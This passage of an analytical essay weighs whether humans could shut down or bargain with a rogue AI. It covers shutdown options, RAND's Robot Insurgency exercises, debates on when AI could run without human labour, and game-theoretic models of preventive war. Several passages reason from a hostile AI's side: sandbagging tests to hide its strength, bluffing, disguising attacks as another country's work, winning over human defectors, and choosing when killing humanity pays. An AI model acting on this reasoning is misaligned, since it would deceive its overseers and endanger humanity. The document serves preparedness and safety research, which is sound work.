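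The pulses would also destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option. He thinks authorities who know which sites an AI is using would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region.

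People might try to shut down the global internet to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer concludes that this would be extremely difficult, because the internet has few central points of failure and its traffic can usually take another route. Many companies and governments would have to act together, most of them outside American control. Even then, a capable AI might still find ways to communicate. People would lose systems that run finance, factories and emergency services. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so they would still need to remove it, and to organise that work without the internet.

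Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with specialised AI tools. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and another would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built them. The second kind would have an advantage if people gave it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal computing power where it could. But the limits that kept it under human control might make it lose to an unrestrained opponent, and without those limits it might go rogue too.

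Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably defeat an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one.

Humans could have something to bargain with even if they couldn't defeat an AI. An internet shutdown that slowed an AI for a few weeks would be a failure by Vermeer's standard, but the AI might have made concessions to avoid the delay. The bigger problem is that a shutdown would also harm people. The bargaining model assumes that they would fight if they got no deal, but an AI might not believe that they would shut down their own hospitals and banks.

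### Sabotage between states

Governments may develop ways to sabotage one another's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the major powers may soon deter each other from dangerous AI projects much as they deter nuclear attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state seemed close to an AI that would upset the balance of power, its rivals could deter it by threatening to disable the project, for instance by cyberattack. They say they are describing where states are heading, not calling for attacks.

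*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. This arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. For example, if a state has an 80% chance of noticing a secret project and a 50% chance of stopping one it notices, it stops 40% of secret projects. If better algorithms let projects run on smaller, less visible sites, and the chance of noticing them falls to 40%, the state stops only 20%.

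*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in hardware and algorithms is likely to make deterrence by threat of sabotage temporary. Such deterrence also works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not. A state that did not realise its rivals considered its project intolerable would not be deterred, and its rivals would then have to carry out the threat or abandon it. Sabotage might escalate into war, although the paper notes that an unrestrained race would also raise that risk.

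Deterrence between states could still help humans against an AI. If an AI captured one country's government, a second country with the means to sabotage AI projects could still use them. But an AI in a targeted project would risk sabotage even if it behaved well. *Against racing to AGI* also considers whether states would train their AIs to strongly favour their own state and police its rivals, which might make the AIs more inclined to seek power. The paper leaves open how much difference this would make, since states would train AIs to serve their own interests anyway.

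### Whether people would carry out a threat

In Thompson's sanction game, people punish an AI only if punishing it leaves them better off than giving in. During a handover, this condition becomes harder to meet even if every off-switch keeps working. Suppose an AI is about to take a tenth of humanity's income, and people can prevent this by shutting it down. If the AI produces 5% of their income, shutting it down costs them half as much as giving in. If it produces 40%, shutting it down costs them four times as much, and the AI knows this.

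People would have less reason to hold back from mass destruction if they expected the AI to kill them, because they would have nothing left to protect. Threats of such destruction are therefore more believable when people are trying to survive than when they are trying to get a larger share of resources or keep political power. An AI that wanted to avoid a desperate fight could take control gradually, so that there was no clear moment for people to decide their lives were at stake.

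Smaller threats are easier to believe. Closing one data centre might lower people's income by less than the AI had tried to take from them, so they could do it without ruining themselves, and close another if the AI didn't stop. But the AI would also lose less each time, and it could move its work elsewhere between closures.

Backups would make a shutdown less painful for people. Amazon's customers could manage without the damaged data centres once they had moved elsewhere. A country whose hospitals, food suppliers and banks could run for several months without advanced AI would have more believable leverage than one with a better off-switch and no backups. The backups would have to be separate from the AI, or people would lose them in the same shutdown.

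### Divided humans

Humans might not act together. Companies that own AI systems would lose their most valuable assets in a shutdown. A government might keep its data centres open while others closed theirs, hoping to become the world's leading power. Some people might think the AI was in the right, or accept its offer of money or protection.

Suppose an effective shutdown needs ten governments and companies, and each has an independent 90% chance of taking part. The chance that all ten take part is only about 35%. To prevent the shutdown, the AI would need to win over just one of them, and it could offer that one generous terms.

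Goldstein thinks a conflict might be a civil war, with AIs and humans living in the same state like two ethnic groups. AIs would not need a government of their own to fight such a war, because loosely coordinated systems could disrupt human government as guerrillas do. He is especially concerned about countries with weak institutions, where civil war is more likely and where AIs that won could found a state. An AI state would have territory, and perhaps human citizens whom other governments would be reluctant to harm.

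The prospect of human allies makes a shutdown less of a threat to an AI, but also gives it a reason to treat some people well. An AI that depended on human partners would have to keep at least those partners alive and satisfied, although it could abandon them once it no longer needed them.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

People would also have to realise that an AI was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Fifty participants, 17 of them current or former US government principals or staff, played senior national security officials advising the president.

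The crisis began with a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless cars, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, without communicating or revealing any motive.

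The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined their chance to respond correctly a week later.

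Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government had little ability to shut these machines down selectively. It did not know which were most vulnerable, and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, including foreign ones. They also wanted a plan prepared before the crisis, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

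In the two exercises that discussed what the public should do, the players disagreed. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Some players also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so the government might struggle to communicate with the public.

RAND wrote the week's delay into the scenario, so the exercises do not show how long it would take to identify an AI attacker. Most participants were analysts, and in two hours they could discuss a shutdown but not attempt one. The conflict between the possible responses seems a more solid finding, because it follows from what each response requires. An AI could exploit this conflict by making its attack look like another country's work.

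Poor attribution also weakens deterrence. Myerson measures a threat by how much misbehaviour raises the chance of punishment. Suppose humans blame the AI for 50% of its own attacks and 20% of attacks by others, and whenever they blame it, they have a 60% chance of shutting it down. The AI then has a 30% chance of being shut down after its own attack and a 12% chance after someone else's, so attacking raises the chance by only 18 percentage points. If humans always identified the attacker, with the same 60% chance of shutting it down, attacking would raise the chance by 60 points.

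### Misjudged strength and missing limits

Even a real and believable threat might fail if the two sides disagreed about how much damage it would do. Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and AIs might misjudge each other. They have no past wars to learn from, and they would fight with new kinds of weapons. People cannot read an AI's abilities or intentions from its internal workings. New abilities can appear suddenly as developers add data and compute, which makes older measurements a poor guide. Even with the same evidence, humans and AIs might analyse it so differently that they reached different conclusions.

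Disagreement about how much damage humans could do can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose everyone knows the AI is certain to win, but humans think they could destroy 20% of the prize before they lost, while the AI thinks they could destroy only 1%. Humans might then hold out for 20%, but the AI would not offer more than 1%. Humans would do better to accept the 1% than to fight and get nothing, but they might not discover this until the war had begun.

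Goldstein proposes monitoring AI capabilities more closely and designing AIs to analyse information more as humans do. Monitoring would mainly help people judge the AI's strength, and would not help the AI judge how much damage people could do or whether they would be willing to do it.

He also expects the two sides to have trouble limiting a war once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare civilians or prisoners, or keep the fighting within certain borders. When they have no formal agreement, they rely on what he calls focal points, which are obvious similarities between the sides that each expects the other to respect. For example, an army may spare its enemy's cities because it wants its own spared. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so it is unclear what humans could spare in return for the safety of their own civilians and cities.

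Without such limits, small threats would lose much of their advantage. People might be willing to close one data centre if they expected the AI to respond on a similar scale, but not if they expected escalation to total war. The AI would have the same worry about retaliating. Each side might therefore let small violations pass until one of them went too far.

Goldstein suggests creating more similarities between humans and AIs, for example by giving AIs physical territory. Humans could then promise not to attack large data centres in return for AIs promising not to attack cities. But losing a data centre might matter much less to an AI with plenty of copies than losing a city would to people, and a promise to spare both would then protect the AI's compute while reducing human leverage.

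### Testing human leverage

Drills could settle some of these questions. A developer could try to stop every known copy of a model, record how long it took, and check whether any copies were still running. A government and the owners of a group of data centres could practise closing them. These drills would be more informative if the people running them did not know in advance which model or site they would have to stop.

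Recovery times matter as much as shutdown times. The South Korean fire and the strikes on Amazon show how long it can take people to restore ordinary computing services, but not how quickly an AI could resume its own work from copies elsewhere, especially if it could direct the repairs. A controlled test could measure this by removing part of a model's compute and timing how long the remaining systems took to return to their previous output. With better records of where the other three quarters of AI compute is, researchers could tell how much of it people could reach.

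RAND plans to run the Robot Insurgency exercise again, possibly with faster attribution or more protection for infrastructure, and to have players criticise plans prepared in advance. If players still hesitated when they had a workable plan and knew that an AI was responsible, the problem would be their unwillingness to act. Governments could study willingness more directly by running hospitals, payment systems and food supplies without advanced AI for a few days at a time and seeing which failed first.

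An AI would have less reason to test people's resolve if published results showed that they could shut it down and manage without it for months. But a detailed account would also show it which weaknesses to exploit. Governments could publish how long the shutdown and recovery took and keep the procedures secret. If the tests went badly, they might prefer to publish nothing, but an AI could infer from their silence that the tests had failed.

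## How long AI systems will need human labour

An AI could defend every data centre on Earth and still lose them all if nobody kept the power stations running. While people do that work, an AI that killed them would destroy itself. Human labour therefore gives people leverage without anyone having to make or carry out a threat, because the power would fail once the engineers were dead.

For an AI that can't survive without people, killing everyone would push d, the cost of conflict, close to 1. Dependence protects people less against harms short of killing. If an AI took people's savings or their votes, the power would stay on unless the engineers went on strike, which would also cut off electricity to their own families. Technicians in chip factories could strike with less immediate harm to the public, but this would also hurt the AI less at first, because its existing chips would keep working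 for years.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because people disagree so much about what counts as artificial general intelligence. To meet Cotra's definition, AI systems would have to be able to keep multiplying indefinitely without people. Besides intelligence, they would need machines to do the physical work, or a way to build those machines before the existing equipment failed.

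Just to stay switched on, they would have to operate robots that maintained the power supply and the buildings housing their chips. They could make some extra copies by improving their software, but eventually they would need more hardware. With today's technology, that would mean:

- mining high-purity quartz and turning it into silicon wafers
- etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines
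- constructing data centres and new power sources
- building and repairing the robots that did all this.

Over longer periods, AI systems would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Human labour could become much less important to this work before it became unnecessary. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing every human from farming would still cut output by 100%, despite tractors and harvesters. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people, and "supremacy" for the point at which the sector would produce more without them. Once AI production reached adequacy, killing everyone would no longer be suicidal for an AI, although the AI might lose most of its output for a long time. At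 supremacy, people's labour would no longer give them any leverage.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in January that it might happen within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and other robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

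Lee expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones needed to replace human workers. He argues from Starship's delivery robots, which worked well but spread slowly. When he saw them at George Mason University six years earlier, he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back.

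Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself.

Self-driving cars, however, arrived late despite plenty of money and enthusiasm. In 2015 the head of Google's project said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. More than a decade later, the project's successor, Waymo, operates in 11 cities (Lee, Understanding AI, 2026). Part of the delay came from having to drive safely among the public and satisfy regulators. An AI that had killed everyone would have neither problem, but it would need enough robots before doing so, and companies will build them in large numbers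 only if they are useful in a world full of people.

### Robot brains and robot bodies

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robots lack the sensors even to collect good training data about touch. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people do and more cheaply within decades. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

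Recent tests support Cotra's view of the controlling AI. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's models operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, repeating each 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before on that test. The improvement came from a better model and did not require better robot hands.

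There are still many things that language models can't do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

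The models are also slow. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best one completes about a tenth of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would complete about nine in ten, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter. Three months of unusually fast progress is a short period to extrapolate from, but Cotra's forecast depends on progress of this sort, which Lee does not expect.

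Google DeepMind's factory trial in November 2026 was closer to ordinary work. Its Gemini Robotics models controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. The robots' maker said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, or how long and how fast they worked.

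A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails about once in 25 attempts, and somebody has to correct the mistake. A job of 20 consecutive steps, each with that success rate, would be finished without a failure only 44% of the time. Hands may also remain a weak point. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid using DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

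Motors wear out even with better control. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down, according to Understanding AI. Some robots made by Agility Robotics began to collapse after thousands of steps, and a human engineer had to find the cause: a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent, so a cable came loose whenever the robots crouched. Lee's strongest point is that an AI without people would need robots that could diagnose such faults in one another.

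### How many robots

Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. The investor Palihapitiya (2026) writes in *Physical AI* that, at that rate, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. That implies companies sold fewer than about 8,200 of them in 2025.

If production doubled every year from that level, it would take about 14 years to make 100 million robots. It would take about seven if Tesla's line soon ran at full capacity and world production then doubled every year. The shorter timeline fits Cotra's forecast. But Tesla's line has not yet made the million robots it was designed to make, and the company may not find buyers for them. Palihapitiya cites Anthropic research finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time.

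The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If a factory made a million a year and each lasted five years, five million would eventually be working at any one time. If each broke down after a week and nobody could repair it, only about 19,000 would be working. Lee thinks no business would want a robot whose elbow motor fails every week.

### Knowledge inside chip factories

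An AI might have plenty of robots and still not know how to use a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of specialists in Taiwan, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

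Cotra gives two answers. Companies might train AIs to do these specialists' work before any crisis, because it would be profitable. Or the AIs might be intelligent enough to start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace factory staff. Doing so would save their salaries, but he suspects that factories have already automated most routine work and that the remaining people mainly fix things. Cotra and the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, expect the benefit to come from building many more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, and companies trying to open factories in the United States have struggled to find trained workers.

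But equipment may be a tighter limit than staff. In *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026), Intel's chief technology officer says that today's global stock of chipmaking tools would only let Intel double its output of the most advanced wafers. By comparison, AI compute has grown threefold a year for a decade. Automating the technicians' work would not supply the missing tools, so chipmakers may buy those first. However, the shortage also gives toolmakers a reason to automate their own factories, where much of the hardest knowledge lies.

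Collier also asked about the thousands of products that go into chips and power plants, many of them too obscure for anyone to train an AI specially to make them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could do this work. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but broad training later taught language models to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She expects physical skills to follow a similar path. If they don't, a single component that no robot had been trained to make could keep an AI dependent on people long after robots had taken over the best-known factories.

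### Routes without humanoid robots

An AI might not need much of this industry. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing humans and robots in laboratory experiments to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Machines that did the same could eventually run an AI without quartz mines or lithography.

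Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way to do without human labour, but thinks it could take a different kind of technology and decades of work. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in many respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Human bodies may be similarly hard to match because, unlike motors, they heal. The comparison can also support Cotra, since aeroplanes became useful without copying birds. Lee and Cotra mainly disagree about how quickly a far more intelligent system could invent something radically new, which no robot test can settle.

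### Killing first and rebuilding later

An AI could attack before it was running a complete economy, as long as it was confident that it could build one afterwards. Without people, national power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can work for decades without a grid. An AI with some panels, a stock of chips and a few robots able to repair one another could survive on a small scale while it worked out how to build the rest of the economy.

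This makes Lee's figure of 100 million robots less reassuring. That many might be necessary to replace people in the present economy, but a surviving AI could start with far fewer. If 10,000 robots could double their number every two years, they would reach ten million in about 20 years. Starting with 1,000 would add less than seven years. Whether the robots can build more robots therefore matters much more than how many there are at first, because every robot will eventually break.

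On Toby Ord's figures, a patient AI that spent 50 years rebuilding would lose only about one part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies. A 1% chance of never recovering would be an expected loss a million times larger. So for such an AI, dependence on human labour protects people mainly through the risk that rebuilding fails completely.

How strongly that risk deters an AI depends on what it expects if it waits. Suppose it thinks it would have a 60% chance of rebuilding after killing everyone. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that people will shut it down before it becomes self-sufficient, it should wait. If it puts that chance at 50%, killing them now gives it better odds.

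Cotra expects a confusing period when people still do some jobs in AI production and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them. Humans might then overestimate how much a strike would hurt. An AI might also overestimate its own ability to rebuild without people. Its need for human labour would then protect nobody, because it would kill everyone and only afterwards slowly fail as its last machines broke.

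### Who would be protected

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep those workers alive, but not all 8.2 billion people. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many it would need. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and taking directions from an AI through earpieces. She thinks an AI civilisation with millions of robots could plausibly get by with only thousands of human workers.

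Lee agrees that human labour directed by AI could be enough to run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought also expects AI-directed labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires advances only in thinking and planning. But Lee expects an AI to need tens of millions of people, although he isn't sure of the figure. Someone would have to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and be on hand at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of each job, but a person would have to be nearby for the rest.

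The table shows how many people these workforces would protect. The last two columns assume, purely for illustration, that each worker needs nine other people, such as children, farmers and doctors.

| Workers the AI needs | Share of humanity | People protected, with nine others per worker | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 0.12% | 100 million | 1.2% |
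| 100 million | 1.2% | 1 billion | 12% |

Even the largest workforce would leave out most of humanity. But if Lee's higher numbers are right, more people might be protected than the table suggests. An AI that needed workers at mines, ports and power stations on every continent would find it hard to kill everyone around them without losing the workers too. If it needed only 1,000 people, it could gather them at one site and do without everyone else.

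A smaller workforce would also be easier to control. Paying workers a million dollars a year each would cost $1 billion for 1,000 people and $10 trillion for ten million. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough for a takeover. These workers could still stop production, since a system that is 99% automated fails without the last 1%, but they would all have to refuse together while the AI watched them closely.

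Taking direction from an AI would weaken human workers' position further. A technician who alone can fix a machine can demand a great deal, but someone who follows instructions through an earpiece can demand much less, because the AI could replace them with anyone hungry or frightened enough to do the work. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that. But an AI could tempt them with high wages long before it had to use force, and many might see nothing wrong with the job.

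Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The need for human labour could therefore delay extinction without preventing a takeover. The survivors might be well fed but enslaved, as in Thompson's model of an AI that lives off human output.

### What would change the forecasts

Cotra and Lee would watch many of the same things. Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robotics stopped improving over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer. Lee would move his forecast earlier if companies made large numbers of cheap, easily repaired humanoids, even with poor hands, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. Black (2026) points out in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the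 Hype* that Agility Robotics, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, will report every quarter on demand for its humanoids and any mechanical problems.

Cotra and Lee would interpret a boom in specialised robots differently. Cotra counts any machine that takes over human tasks in AI production as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee thinks rapid progress with few humanoid robots would suggest that people were keeping an essential role, carrying parts to stationary machines and repairing the machines when they broke.

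Cotra most wants a map of the whole AI production process that shows what people and machines do at each step. She guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track that number as it falls. They could also record how long it takes to train a replacement for each job, because specialists who are hard to replace have more bargaining power than the same number of workers following instructions through an earpiece.

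Two demonstrations would be especially worrying. One would be a chip factory or power station that ran for a year, repairs included, without human help from inside or outside. The other would be a group of robots that built and repaired more robots from raw materials. Even a small, slow group would matter, since an AI that owned one might be willing to wait decades for it to grow. But an AI that developed self-replicating biological machines could stop needing people without either demonstration or any more humanoid robots.

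## How fast the bargaining window could close

People may have leverage over an AI this year and know that they will have less next year. A deal made now is then hard to rely on, because the AI could demand better terms once it is stronger. This commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides agree about each other's strength and would be better off at peace.

### Why promises from a growing AI fail

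Goldstein models the problem as two rounds of bargaining. In the first, humans and an AI choose between a deal and a war, and the winner of a war keeps everything in both rounds. If they make a deal, they choose again in the second round, when the AI may be more likely to win a war.

Let h₁ be humans' chance of winning a war now and h₂ their chance later. Fighting destroys a share d of everything, and the later period counts W times as much as the first. Then:

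- Fighting now is worth h₁(1−d)(1+W) to humans.
- Peace is worth at most 1 + W·h₂(1−d) to them.

The 1 in the second formula represents everything available in the first period, the most an AI could hand over in that period. Later, the AI will concede only what humans could then win by force, which is h₂(1−d). The table uses W = 10 and d = 0.1.

| Humans' chance now | Humans' chance later | Fighting now | Peace, at most | Result |
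|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.95 | 1.45 | Humans gain by striking first |
| 50% | 45% | 4.95 | 5.05 | Peace holds |
| 10% | 5% | 0.99 | 1.45 | It is too late to gain by striking |

If humans expect their chance of winning a war to fall from 50% to 5%, fighting now is worth 4.95 to them, while they can expect only 0.45 from the later period if they wait. The AI would have to give them 4.5 now to make up the difference, but it has only 1 to give. Both sides would do better with an equal split in both periods, which would give each 5.5 instead of the 4.95 each expects from war. But once the second period came, the AI could cut the humans' share to what they could win by fighting. Humans who foresee this do better to attack while they still have an even chance.

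If humans expect their chance of winning a war to fall only to 45%, the AI can keep the peace by giving them 90% of the first period's resources. Humans who start with a 10% chance would settle for 54% of those resources, a large share for people who would probably lose a war. In effect, the AI is compensating them in advance for the strength they are about to lose. They would have no reason to attack even if they expected to have no chance later, because fighting is worth 0.99 to them and the AI could give them more than that immediately.

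The more patient humans are, the more attractive an attack becomes. If the later period counted 100 times as much as the first, a fall from 50% to 49% would be enough to make humans strike. Better bargaining terms might not prevent an attack. If humans could make the final offer in the second period, they would also keep whatever was saved by avoiding war, but that would raise the value of peace in the first row of the table to only 2.45.

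The model also assumes that victory lasts. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which is a problem for humans too. If winning a war gave humans only a 20% chance of still being in control in the later period, fighting in the first row would be worth 1.35, slightly less than peace. A preventive attack, meaning an attack on a rising power before it becomes too strong, makes sense for humans only if it also stops anyone from building the next dangerous AI.

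### Striking first and hiding strength

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a preventive attack. An attack on an early AI might be much less dramatic, since a developer could shut down the model and abandon the project.

A growing AI would normally rather wait. In the first row of the table, it would get 9.55 if humans let it grow, even after giving them everything in the first period, but only 4.95 if they attacked. If attacking before humans did raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, striking first would be worth 5.94. The AI would then strike first if it thought humans were more than about 78% likely to attack. Humans who realised this would have even more reason to hurry. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that gains from moving first, and in disputes over things that affect future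 bargaining power.

Hiding its strength might be safer for the AI. Humans keep the peace if they expect their chance of winning a war to fall to 45%, so an AI that will soon push it down to 5% gains if they believe the higher number. It might mislead them by deliberately doing badly on tests. It could also exaggerate its present strength while hiding how fast it was growing, since people who already have only a 10% chance gain nothing by attacking. Goldstein expects bluffing to work unusually well between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are so uncertain. A successful bluff might prevent a war, but people would lose their leverage while thinking they had plenty of time to use it.

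### Gradual and sudden shifts

A fall in people's chance of winning a war from 50% to 5% need not cause one if it is slow enough. Suppose each period is a year and people value next year's resources about 9% less than this year's. All future years together then count ten times as much as the present one. Starting from a 50% chance, people would accept a fall of about six percentage points in the first year without attacking. By the same calculation for later years, their chance could fall to 5% over six years without giving them a reason to attack, although the AI would have to hand over nearly everything in the meantime.

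Goldstein takes the distinction between gradual and sudden shifts from Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide territory. In each period, one state announces a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory each side held in the previous period determines its chance of winning.

If gaining a little territory only ever slightly changes a state's chance of winning a war, war never happens, because one state can always find a demand that the other would rather accept than fight over. War becomes possible if the chance can jump, for instance when one state gains land on the far side of a river or mountain range that had protected its neighbour.

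But peace in this model can still end badly for the weaker state. If small gains in territory improve the odds of winning a war enough, the weaker state makes one concession after another until it has little or nothing left, and eventually prefers to "go out of business" quietly. If territory matters less in war, the same process usually leads to a stable division. So if an AI could turn each new data centre into a large military advantage, gradual change might let it take everything without a fight.

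This result may also not apply to AI, because power in Fearon's model shifts only when one state gives up territory, whereas an AI could become stronger through training even if humans conceded nothing. Goldstein also expects some sudden jumps in AI power, from unexpected new abilities and from AI systems that help to improve AI. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a fast shift gives the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

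### Bargains that shift power themselves

Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power, which makes them hard to accept. Goldstein compares them to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever controlled the high ground would have a decisive advantage in the next war.

An off-switch would have a similar effect. Suppose humans and an AI each have an even chance of winning, and a reliable off-switch would raise the humans' chance to 90%. The AI would then be the side that expects to decline. Fighting would be worth 4.95 to it, while accepting the switch would be worth at most 1.9, even if humans gave it everything in the first period. Giving the AI a right to improve itself would instead shift power away from humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited self-improvement would still mean that humans accept a limited loss of power.

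Fearon's model suggests that smaller steps could help. Humans might ask for an off-switch on only a tenth of the AI's machines, or let it use a fixed amount of compute each year to improve itself. But an AI that can restart from a single surviving copy might lose little if the switch covered 90% of its machines, and everything if it covered all of them. The balance of power would then shift abruptly at the last few machines, much as it can when a state crosses a river. Compute is easier to divide, but humans could not be sure how much stronger a given amount would make the AI.

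### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence about speed comes from tests of AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On mostly software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

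Models did less well when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak judgement might matter a great deal in a war, where nobody can check a plan automatically before trying it.

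The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean steady improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

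*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those from Google's. An AI may do well on tidy test problems long before it can carry out a complicated operation while people try to stop it.

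### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress may be accelerating, which would make it harder for people to plan. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

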